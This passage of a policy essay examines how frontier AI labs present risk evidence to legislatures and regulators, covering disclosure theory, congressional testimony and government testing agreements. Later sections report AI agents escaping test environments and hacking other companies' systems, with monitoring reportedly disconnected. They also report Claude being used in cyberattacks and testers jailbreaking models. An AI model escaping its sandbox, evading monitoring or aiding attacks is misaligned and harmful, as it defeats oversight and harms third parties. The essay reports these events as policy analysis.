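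That last condition often fails. Ronald Dye showed in 1985, in work on company managers and investors, that an audience can't reliably infer bad news from silence when it doesn't know whether there is any news. Suppose the official thinks there is an even chance that the lab ran the test. A silent lab might then be hiding a bad result or have nothing to report. In equilibrium, labs with results below 0.586 disclose them, labs with worse results keep quiet, and the official responds to silence as they would to a disclosed result of 0.586. The worst 41% of results stay hidden. Even if the official is 90% sure that the lab ran the test, the worst 24% stay hidden.

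This applies to frontier labs. They choose which evaluations to run, and no outsider has a full list. An uplift study with human volunteers is also expensive enough that a lab can plausibly say it never ran one. When former staff accused OpenAI of withholding unwelcome economic findings, outsiders couldn't tell whether the papers were missing or had never existed. A lab that wants stronger rules can exploit the same doubt by holding back a reassuring result. One remedy is to make labs publish a list of the dangerous-capability tests they have run, even without the results. An official who saw a test listed without a result could then infer, as Milgrom's argument suggests, that the result would weaken the lab's case.

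Much of what labs tell governments falls between cheap talk and proof. A lab can misstate a result, but it may face consequences if a regulator investigates or an employee leaks the data. Kartik's model extends Crawford and Sobel's by adding a penalty for lying. Senders exaggerate by predictable amounts, so receivers can correct for it. Near the top of the scale, however, senders have no room left to exaggerate, so their claims bunch together and receivers can't tell them apart. In practice, higher penalties for false statements would make a lab's moderate claims more informative before they made its most alarming claims much more so.

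### Actions that cost something

A lab can also back a claim with a costly signal, which is an action that is credible because someone who did not believe the claim would not take it. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 for job applicants, who may show their ability by finishing a degree that less able people would find too hard.

Suppose a lab warns that its new model is dangerous and delays the release. The delay costs it $50 million, and if officials believe the warning, they will adopt rules worth $30 million to the lab. A lab that thinks the model is safe would lose $20 million by delaying. A lab that thinks the model is dangerous also expects the delay to save it $40 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so it gains $20 million. Only the second lab would delay, so officials can infer from a delay that the lab believes its warning. If the delay cost $20 million instead, both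 labs would delay, and officials could not infer from it what either lab believes.

So the size of the sacrifice matters less than whether an insincere lab would have made it too, which is hard for outsiders to judge. A lab may give up little by delaying a release if it was short of computing power anyway, and tighter safeguards may please business customers. Anthropic probably gave something up by releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models, but officials had no way to know how much, and critics who suspect labs of seeking rules that burden their rivals can always propose a hidden benefit. Even a real sacrifice is evidence only of what the lab believes, and the lab may have overestimated the danger.

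### Help, overload and the roles of experts

All these models treat evidence as a way to change an official's mind. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that much lobbying instead helps legislators act on views they already hold. This would explain why lobbyists spend a lot of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if the aim is persuasion. Legislators have many goals but limited time and staff. A lobbyist who brings analysis, draft text and answers to opponents' arguments lets an ally do more on an issue than the office could manage alone, so the bill moves faster and is better defended.

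Frontier labs can offer a lot of this kind of help, because few legislative offices employ anyone who can interpret a capability evaluation. A lab can also communicate in more detail with allies, because their aims differ little from its own. A researcher who looked only for legislators who switched sides after a briefing would miss this kind of influence. This help is useful, but allies have little reason to look for flaws in it.

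More information can also make an official worse off. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" to describe how regulated parties gain control over a decision through the volume and complexity of what they submit. She was writing about US rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites written comments. The Supreme Court has read the law to impose a procedural duty to consider and respond to those comments (Levin, 2025). The law doesn't require commenters to be brief or clear, so a company with many experts can overwhelm the agency's staff and exhaust opponents who have fewer. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) cites research finding that individuals tended to send mass comments with little new in them, while organised interests sent very large submissions that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

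Unlike the hiding in Dye's model, information capture works even if every page is accurate. An official may receive the result that matters and never find it. A long system card could have this effect without anyone intending it.

Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) is about what experts should do when values conflict and the science is uncertain. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choice towards one policy, while an honest broker widens or clarifies the choice by setting out options that different people might prefer for different reasons. A science arbiter answers factual questions without discussing the policy options. Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to experts who advocate while claiming only to report the science.

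A lab can be a decent science arbiter on a narrow question, such as whether its model completed a 32-step network attack. It will find it much harder to be an honest broker, who must present the full range of policy options, because some of those options could hurt the lab badly, such as strict liability or a licensing system that favours its competitors. Officials lose little if a lab advocates openly, provided they also hear from someone else.

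### What makes a legislator pay attention

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran the experiment closest to this subject. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI for legislators. They randomly assigned each office an email that told a story, one that offered expert information with a fact sheet, or a control version that only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either economic and international competition or ethical and social effects. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

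*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the journal article on the experiment, measured engagement by link clicks and by webinar registration and attendance. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that either worked better. The economic and ethical versions did equally well. States with less experience of AI policy engaged more. So did legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, which means that the legislatures that most need outside information were less likely to take it up.

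The study is strong evidence that technical content doesn't put legislators off, and that it has no special advantage in getting their attention. The findings apply only partly to frontier labs. The study measured clicks, which don't show how legislators would vote or even whether they believed what they read. The sender was a non-partisan group with no product to sell, and a company that emailed the same fact sheet might have met more suspicion. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT, when few legislators had heard much about AI.

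Experiments on other subjects suggest that a story's effect depends a good deal on whose story it is. In five randomised trials of 5,946 to 11,212 emails each, Penn State researchers sent legislators fact sheets on substance use. Recipients were more likely to click on the fact sheet when the sender told their own story, according to Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention*. When the story was about somebody else, they opened, answered and clicked less often. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories could even weaken state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Loria, Pugel and colleagues (2025), in *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers’ attention to climate change*, found that common advocacy techniques added nothing to the effect of the emails. In Denmark, Roman Senninger and Henrik Seeberg offered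 more than 6,000 political candidates different kinds of report, and statistics and public opinion drew the most interest, according to PoliSciData's *Why Politicians Click*. These results don't support a general rule that politicians prefer stories to numbers. A red-teamer who describes what they saw may do better than a lobbyist who retells it, but no trial has tested this.

Face-to-face briefings are closer to what labs do in Washington. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes an experiment by Adam Zelizer, who worked for a caucus in a southern state legislature and prepared briefings on 16 real bills. He briefed about 75 legislators on four randomly chosen bills each, so he could compare a legislator's positions on those four with positions on the other twelve. The briefings affected legislators' positions, and colleagues who had not been briefed took cues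 from those who had. A lab may therefore not need to reach every member of a committee if it can convince the few whom others consult. But Zelizer briefed on behalf of the legislators' own caucus, and a lab's representative would have to earn their trust.

### What labs and others put in writing

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) counted the sources cited in written responses to 40 requests for views on AI from 10 federal agencies. They removed comments shorter than two pages, form letters and other unsuitable material, which reduced 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used language models to extract every cited source and checked samples by hand. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows how other groups compared at the same length.

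| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Business | 1.00 | (baseline) |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited roughly eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave the formal argument to the associations that represent them. Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citations, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses.

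Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture, and that businesses act as issue advocates while civil society groups act as honest brokers. The counts are useful, but they don't fully support either conclusion. Wagner was worried about volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes much of the difference in volume. The study also excluded second and later attachments, which might contain some of the excess material. And many of the 40 requests never led to a regulation, so commenters had less reason to prepare for a lawsuit. The conclusion about honest brokers goes too far because the study didn't record which policies a comment supported, and a campaign group could cite forty varied sources that all favor the same policy.

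A more basic problem for frontier labs is that the business category includes every kind of company that answered, and most of them have never trained a frontier model. The study also measures evidence by citations to existing documents, but a lab's most valuable evidence is often a result it is reporting for the first time. A paragraph describing an unpublished red-teaming exercise would count for nothing, while a link to a company blog post would count as one website. The low business figure could therefore reflect labs reporting new results or labs making unsupported claims. An official can't tell which without seeing the data behind the claims, which is a good reason to ask for it.

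Of the citations businesses made to their own research, 64% were to preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. This finding is exploratory and deserves follow-up, since the business figure rests on only 117 citations. Preprints are also normal in AI research, where a model may be replaced before a journal finishes reviewing a paper about it, and they made up 42% of all research citations in the comments.

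### Whether agencies act on comments

An agency can discuss a comment at length without changing its rule. Alexander Love's 2026 study, as summarised by Tran and colleagues, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Agencies often cited comments they later rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love's explanation is that a detailed reply protects the agency in court while it keeps its own policy. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made some change on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the substance succeeded noticeably less often.

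The two numbers measure different things and can't be compared directly, but both suggest that a lab whose comment is quoted in a final rule shouldn't assume the comment changed the rule. Love's result probably applies to any binding federal rule on AI. It applies less to the informal requests that make up much of the AI record so far, where there is often no binding text to change and a lab's comment may instead shape a report or a voluntary standard.

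Regulators say that substance matters. Rachel Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators in 2024, and Tran and colleagues report that the respondents valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. People may remember their own decisions as more evidence-based than they were, but other work points the same way. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) examined comments from members of Congress to the Securities and Exchange Commission on its proposed rules from 2010 to 2022. The Commission was no more responsive to committee chairs or majority-party members than to other members, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* reports that firms and interest groups used their comments on high-stakes financial rules almost entirely to give information and very rarely to threaten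 the agency with political pressure. They may have made such threats elsewhere, since the comments are public.

The EPA is better placed to use technical evidence than the agencies frontier labs deal with. Its staff include many scientists, and environmental laws often define what it must decide, such as the level of a pollutant that protects public health, so a new measurement bears directly on the decision. AI agencies rarely have such a standard. If a lab reports that novices with its model were 1.4 times as likely to complete a laboratory task as those without it, no statute sets the limit for an acceptable increase. The official has to choose a threshold, and that choice can be political even if everyone accepts the number. Labs that want their evidence to count would do well to say in advance which result should trigger which action, and to ask for a change that the agency has the power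 to make.

### Which party's science

In Congress, the use of evidence depends partly on which party controls the committee. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 documents from congressional committees and 191,118 from 121 ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled ones. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science an average of 196 more times in the next two-year term. Documents from left-wing think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-wing ones.

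The parties also cited different papers. Only 5 to 6% of the cited papers appeared in both sides' documents, compared with the 12 to 13% expected if party made no difference. The pattern held even for documents with nearly identical titles. For example, a left-leaning and a right-leaning think tank each published a paper on the minimum wage, one mostly about who gains from it and the other about jobs lost. The two documents cited 62 papers between them, and only one appeared in both.

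Furnas and Wang (2026), in *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, studied the small share of papers that both parties cite. That share was 6.7% of nearly 200,000 distinct papers, according to Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science*. The overlap varies by topic. Furnas told Northwestern University (2026) that Democrats and Republicans have different goals for tax policy but "cite some of the same economists' work", while they share few citations on race, gender or climate.

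The counts in these studies partly reflect whom the majority invited to testify, because committee documents include witnesses' prepared statements. The studies also cover published science, while a lab's evidence is more likely to arrive as a system card or a private briefing. Selective use probably extends to lab evidence too, since committee chairs can pick among true results, as lobbyists can with the trial of 153 novices.

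AI evidence could still end up more like tax economics or more like climate science. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Schiff, 2025) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Legislators of both parties tended to defer to non-partisan experts early on, but that deference later faded. A lab that is already close to one party, or in open conflict with an administration, can count on less deference, however good its tests are.

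## What have labs told legislatures about risk?

Few legislators had taken sides on AI when a frontier lab first testified to Congress. On 30 November 2016 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, appeared at what The Register (2016) called the first Senate hearing on AI. Lab executives have since testified about fake news, biological weapons and competition with China.

Labs' testimony to legislatures usually combines a claim about risk, some evidence for it and a policy request. The table separates these for five appearances, because a witness can be right about a danger without having shown it, or can have good evidence that doesn't support the request.

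| Appearance | Claim about risk | Evidence offered | Policy requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, Senate, November 2016 | Developers should deal with safety early, because it is hard to add later | The history of internet security | Research funding, public measurement of AI progress, meetings between government and industry |
| Clark, House, June 2019 | Fake media will become cheaper and more convincing | OpenAI's tests of GPT-2; a search for free deepfake tools | Government measurement, public education, funding for detection research |
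| Altman, Senate, May 2023 | Increasingly powerful models create serious risks | Over six months of testing on GPT-4, described without results | A licensing agency, tests before release, independent audits |
| Amodei, Senate, July 2023 | In two to three years, AI could let many more people carry out biological attacks | A six-month study, described in outline; growth in computing power | Mandatory tests before release, security for chips and models, funding for measurement |
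| Altman, Senate, May 2025 | New abilities bring new risks, and the US lead over China is small | No test results | Infrastructure, light regulation |

### Asking for measurement

Brockman wrote little about danger in *Statement of Greg Brockman*. He came closest when he compared AI with the internet, whose designers treated security as an afterthought and left companies such as Target open to hackers. OpenAI was then a non-profit research company, and he mostly asked for money for basic research and for better measurement of progress. He also wanted a federal subcommittee to meet with labs, so they could learn what to monitor and give government "the telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses".

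Brockman's best evidence was for the value of measuring AI progress. In 2004, the top entrant in a driverless-car contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, covered 7 miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished an urban course. Anyone could follow that progress without relying on a company's claims. Brockman also reminded senators that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades", which a lab trying to cause alarm or attract investors would probably have left out.

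By 2019 OpenAI was worried about one of its own models. On 13 June, two weeks before he appeared before the House science committee, Clark testified to the House Intelligence Committee about deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. He predicted that the problem would get worse and that few technical fixes would work alone. He said people would have to learn to distrust digital media unless a trustworthy source vouched for it. While preparing the testimony, he and his colleagues had found plenty of free tools online for making deepfakes, some of which ran in a web browser.

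Clark also described OpenAI's tests of GPT-2. When testers gave the model text in the style of a news report, it was more likely to produce something that read like a news article. OpenAI feared that people would use it for propaganda or to impersonate someone who had written a lot online. But Clark told the committee that it was unclear how to generate systematic evidence about this threat, or how to weigh it against the scientific value of releasing the model. OpenAI had decided to be cautious anyway and was publishing larger versions in stages. It released the full model that November and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

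The fear about GPT-2 looks exaggerated in hindsight, but Clark's testimony holds up well. He separated what OpenAI had observed from what it suspected. He also asked for shared measurements of how convincing the fakes were and for a group of specialists inside government to assess AI progress, which would have made it easier to catch OpenAI's errors. He suspected that large-scale regulation would come later but did not ask for it.

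### Altman on approval before release

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company had spent over six months on evaluations, external red-teaming and tests for dangerous abilities before it released GPT-4. According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, he also said that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully and refuse harmful requests than any other widely deployed model of similar capability. His opening statement included no results to support this, although OpenAI had published some in a system card two months earlier.

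Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman proposed:

1. A new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away.
2. Safety standards with specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers.
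3. Audits by independent experts, as well as by the company and the agency.

Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether he agreed that an agency should oversee OpenAI's work, and Altman replied, "We'd be enthusiastic about that." Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses.

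Altman qualified the proposal, telling Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for systems on the way to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for the models available then. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the line should be, Altman replied that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He didn't want to burden smaller companies, individual researchers or open-source projects.

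Two years later, Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be for America to adopt a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He said American companies needed data, chips, infrastructure and the freedom to build products people wanted. Lima-Strong (2025), introducing the transcript for Tech Policy Press, called the hearing a notable shift in posture from 2023.

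The two quotations make the contrast look a little starker than it is. Graham had asked about a nimble agency, while Cruz asked about a heavy-handed one, which few witnesses would endorse. Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient and that some policy was good, and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. Someone could consistently want licences for AGI and oppose an approval process for everything else.

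Altman's other answers make that reading hard to defend. His 2023 list included tests that a model would have to pass before release, which is a form of prior approval. In 2025 he hesitated even over standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), Senator Maria Cantwell asked four witnesses whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Three said yes, but Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

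Altman's forecasts also grew shorter as he turned against licensing. In 2023 he had justified licensing by the power of a technology that might be a long way off. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) recalled that Brockman had told the Senate in 2016 that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, and wrote that OpenAI was now confident of reaching it during President Trump's time in office. So when he told senators that prior approval would be a disaster, he expected the systems he had wanted to license to arrive in less than four years.

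New tests showing that the risk is lower than expected, or experience showing that regulation costs more, could justify a witness's change of position. Altman offered no tests. His written testimony covered risk in a few lines, which said that OpenAI red-teams "relentlessly", and gave far more space to data centres and the benefits of AI. He told Schatz that as he learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid of policy going too far. He also told Cruz that America's lead over China was not huge. Those are reasonable concerns, but a senator could have weighed them without technical knowledge of OpenAI's models or testimony from a lab.

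The political and commercial circumstances had also changed. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, OpenAI was part of a $500 billion infrastructure project, and the committee's chairman was hostile to regulation. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these mattered. The 2023 proposal probably deserved less weight than it received. OpenAI gave up nothing by asking for a licensing agency while no such agency existed, and it could withdraw its support as easily as it had offered it.

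Senators who asked for details in 2025 did not get many. Klobuchar mentioned a news report that hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact) were getting worse, and asked what metrics OpenAI used to check its models for correctness. Altman said that hallucinations were getting much better but named no metric. OpenAI's system card from the previous month showed that its newer o3 model hallucinated on 33% of questions in one test about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. Altman was speaking about progress over several years and may have been right about that longer trend, but he didn't cite the figure his company had published, which would have answered the question.

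Companies have time to look things up before they answer the written questions that follow a hearing. U.S. Senate (2025), the official record, includes OpenAI's answers, some of which are hard to use. Asked whether it still kept the voluntary commitments it had made under President Biden, OpenAI wrote that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development. It was more direct about the commitments it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, saying it was still committed to fulfilling them. When Senator Edward Markey asked how many gigawatt-hours it had taken to train GPT-4.1, OpenAI described its work on efficiency but gave no number. Under the heading of hallucinations, he also asked what OpenAI was doing about the problem. OpenAI answered that its usage policies "are designed to protect against potential harms", but rules about what customers may do can't make a model more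 accurate.

### Amodei's biological forecast

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a more specific claim in July 2023 to the subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) reports that Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could help people misuse biology. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google. The study found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".

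A "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years suggested a substantial risk that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces if companies and governments did not put appropriate safeguards in place. This could greatly increase the number of people with the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

Amodei supported this claim with the study, which he described to senators only "at a very coarse level of detail" while offering private briefings to any senator who wanted more. He also said that US officials who had seen the results found them disquieting. The officials' reaction is weak evidence for anyone who wasn't at the briefing, since it doesn't show which steps the models completed or how often the models failed.

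The forecast's other support was a rough formula for the power of an AI system, which multiplied the number of chips used to train it, the speed of each chip and the efficiency of the algorithms. Amodei estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to five-fold a year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that efficiency doubled every year. Together, these rates imply growth of roughly 6-fold to 20-fold a year. Over the two to three years of the forecast, the total increase would be between 32-fold and 8,000-fold. The estimates gave good reason to expect much better models, but they could not show how much better a model had to be before it could supply the missing steps, so the forecast relied on the judgement of Anthropic and its advisers for that.

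The forecast also lost some of its qualifications during the hearing. Amodei's written testimony had described a substantial risk in two to three years if nobody acted. His spoken statement, in Hendrix's transcript, left out the condition about safeguards. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee and had read the written version, said in his opening remarks that several witnesses expected the worst biological dangers to start appearing in two years, possibly sooner.

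Amodei's requests matched his claim fairly well. He wanted a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, starting with national security risks such as biology, and he suggested that NIST oversee the process. He also asked for controls on chips, strict cybersecurity rules for labs including Anthropic, and public money for the science of testing, which he described as in its infancy. He acknowledged that the tests might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". Like Altman, he gave up nothing by making his proposal. But he named a specific harm and the kind of test that could detect it, so Congress could have acted on the proposal without accepting the date he gave.

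### How the forecast turned out

The first public check came from a competitor, OpenAI, which published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* in January 2024. In the study, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Average accuracy was higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

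This study doesn't conflict with what Amodei had told the Senate, though people who thought the danger exaggerated could cite it against him. He had said that existing models were unreliable and that the serious risk was two to three years away. A small, uncertain benefit from a model released in March 2023 is about what one would expect from his testimony. The study also measured only written answers, and 50 people in each category were too few to rule out a moderate effect.

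In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its safety policy. In one company trial, people who used the model to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic activated the protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, though it had not determined that the model had done so.

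This fits the forecast's schedule well, and because it burdened the company, it is better evidence of sincerity than the testimony was. But it doesn't independently confirm the forecast, because the same company made the forecast, designed the tests, set the threshold and decided what to do about the result. "We can't rule it out" is also a much weaker finding than "the model can fill in all the missing pieces".

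The laboratory trial of 153 novices, though not designed to test the forecast, is a stronger test of it because it used the leading models of mid-2025, when the forecast period was beginning. If those models had supplied everything a beginner lacked, the AI group should have clearly outperformed the internet group, but it didn't. The trial doesn't show how much the same models would help a trained biologist, who already has the hands-on skills that novices lack, or how much newer models would help anyone.

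By July 2026, three years later, the forecast had proved right about the direction and roughly right about when labs would have to take the risk seriously. No public evidence supports its strongest wording. The absence of an AI-assisted biological attack doesn't count against it, because Amodei's written version was conditional on a lack of safeguards and the labs had since added them. That condition also makes the forecast hard to refute. Legislators could have asked him in 2023 what result would prove him wrong, such as the share of weapon-making steps that a model without safeguards should be able to complete by July 2026. The private briefings may have covered this, but a public answer would have given Congress and the public a claim they could check.

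### The Security Council

A week before Amodei's hearing, Clark briefed the United Nations Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He made a similar but more general claim, saying a system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone build a biological weapon. He argued that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone and needed ways to test what the systems could do, but he did not ask for a treaty or a licence.

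The Council was a poor place to examine evidence. Invited speakers and member states mostly read prepared statements at such meetings, so a briefer is unlikely to face follow-up questions like the ones Ossoff put to Altman. The Council could still give the request for testing a wider audience. The speech is unlikely to have led to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which launched that November, because the institute grew out of a taskforce set up before the meeting. Britain held the Council's presidency in the month of the speech. When Altman addressed the Council in September 2026, several governments had scientists who could test a lab's claims themselves, which the Council could not do.

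### From forecasts to incidents

Anthropic's request on chips stayed almost unchanged after 2023. Amodei had put the security of the chip supply chain first in his list of requests, and Clark again argued for strong controls on chip exports when he testified to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party in June 2025. The company softened its position on testing, though less than OpenAI did. Amodei had once asked for a federal law that would require models to pass tests, but by the middle of 2025 he was publicly calling for one that would require labs to disclose their tests and safeguards.

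The evidence had also changed by the time Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, appeared before a House Homeland Security hearing in December 2025, because he could talk about an attack that had already happened. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The company estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and that the attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Graham recommended faster testing of models for national security risks and better sharing of information about threats.

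Legislators can use an incident more easily than an extrapolation because nobody has to argue about whether it is possible. Outsiders still had to rely on Anthropic for the details. Some security researchers complained that its report left out technical traces, such as internet addresses and code samples, that would have let other defenders look for the same attackers. The parts most likely to interest Congress, the attribution to China and the 80% to 90% figure, depended on records that only Anthropic and perhaps the government had seen.

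Labs have less control over the story when the incident is their own. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and hacked into other companies' systems. On 10 August, House Democrats wrote to each company, asking for an explanation and calling for congressional hearings. Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the letter to OpenAI, which had 29 signatures, and the letter to Anthropic had 22, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

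House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how their agents had escaped (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They also asked OpenAI how it monitored its agents during tests and whether the models had evaded its safety controls. They asked Anthropic what safety protocols it had introduced since its agents broke into the systems of three companies.

These questions are better than most of those at the earlier hearings because they concern particular events, and the companies should be able to answer them from their records. The most damaging point in the OpenAI letter, that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests of OpenAI's models, came from a Reuters report rather than the company's disclosure. A lab that voluntarily discloses an incident may hope for credit, but it loses much of that credit if a journalist then supplies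 an important detail.

Only Democrats signed the letters, a sign of how far Congress was from the bipartisan mood of 2023, when Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, ran the hearings together. The Trump administration had said very little in public about the incidents, and three days before the letters went out the president complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business". A bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models had not moved forward. Neither news report included a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the signatories, as members of the House minority, could not schedule a hearing or compel an answer.

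## What do government testing agreements let officials see?

Since 2024, labs have let scientists at government testing institutes run their models under voluntary agreements, often before public release. These scientists depend much less on a lab's description of its own product than the House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 and could only ask what the companies' models had done. Neither group can force a lab to answer questions.

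### From access to feedback

An evaluation begins when a lab gives the institute access to a model. Testers need more than the version customers will use, because if that version refuses to help break into a network, they can't tell whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards blocked the request. Labs therefore often provide a second version with weaker safeguards or none. They do this "frequently" for CAISI, according to NIST's May 2026 press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can measure what the version with reduced safeguards can do, then see how hard it is to get the same help from the customer version.

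Some labs go further and show testers how their safeguards work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving UK AISI prototypes of new safeguards, internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that testers could keep attacking. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar help for both institutes, including the design of its classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations for forbidden content. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether each new attempt was getting closer to succeeding.

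OpenAI acknowledged that its help let UK AISI find some failures that an outsider would have had much more trouble finding. An ordinary criminal has no such help, so a jailbreak found this way gives little idea of how soon an attacker would discover the same weakness.

The testers report what they find to the lab's engineers, who can change the safeguards and send back a new version. The testers can also share results within the government. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who give feedback and may take part in the tests. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where these experts can use knowledge about weapons or attacks that they couldn't share with a company.

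CAISI cannot stop a release, whatever it finds. The agreements have no basis in statute and a lab can withdraw at any time, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. The full terms of the US agreements don't appear to be public. Britain has published short memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these cover broad cooperation and don't give detailed testing rules.

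| Term | What is public about the US agreements | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | CAISI gets access before and after release | The minimum time a lab must allow for tests |
| Version | Labs often reduce or remove safeguards | Which labs did so, and for which models |
| Results | Labs receive feedback, and experts from other agencies may take part | Who received a particular result, and whether a lab can object to its publication |
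| Release | CAISI cannot block it | What officials have asked labs to do in private |

### The American agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. Under these agreements, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) would get access to major new models and work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

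The US and UK AI Safety Institutes published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. The US institute tested the models on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. Claude solved 32.5% of them, compared with 35% for the best comparison model, and o1 solved 45%. The US institute also got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly available jailbreaks.

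Those scores are now of historical interest only, but the reports set a useful precedent because two governments published numbers on named commercial models, with comparisons and warnings about the limited time for testing. The governments didn't judge whether either model was safe to release. Both reports appeared after the models had gone on sale, too late for outsiders to use them in an argument about the launch.

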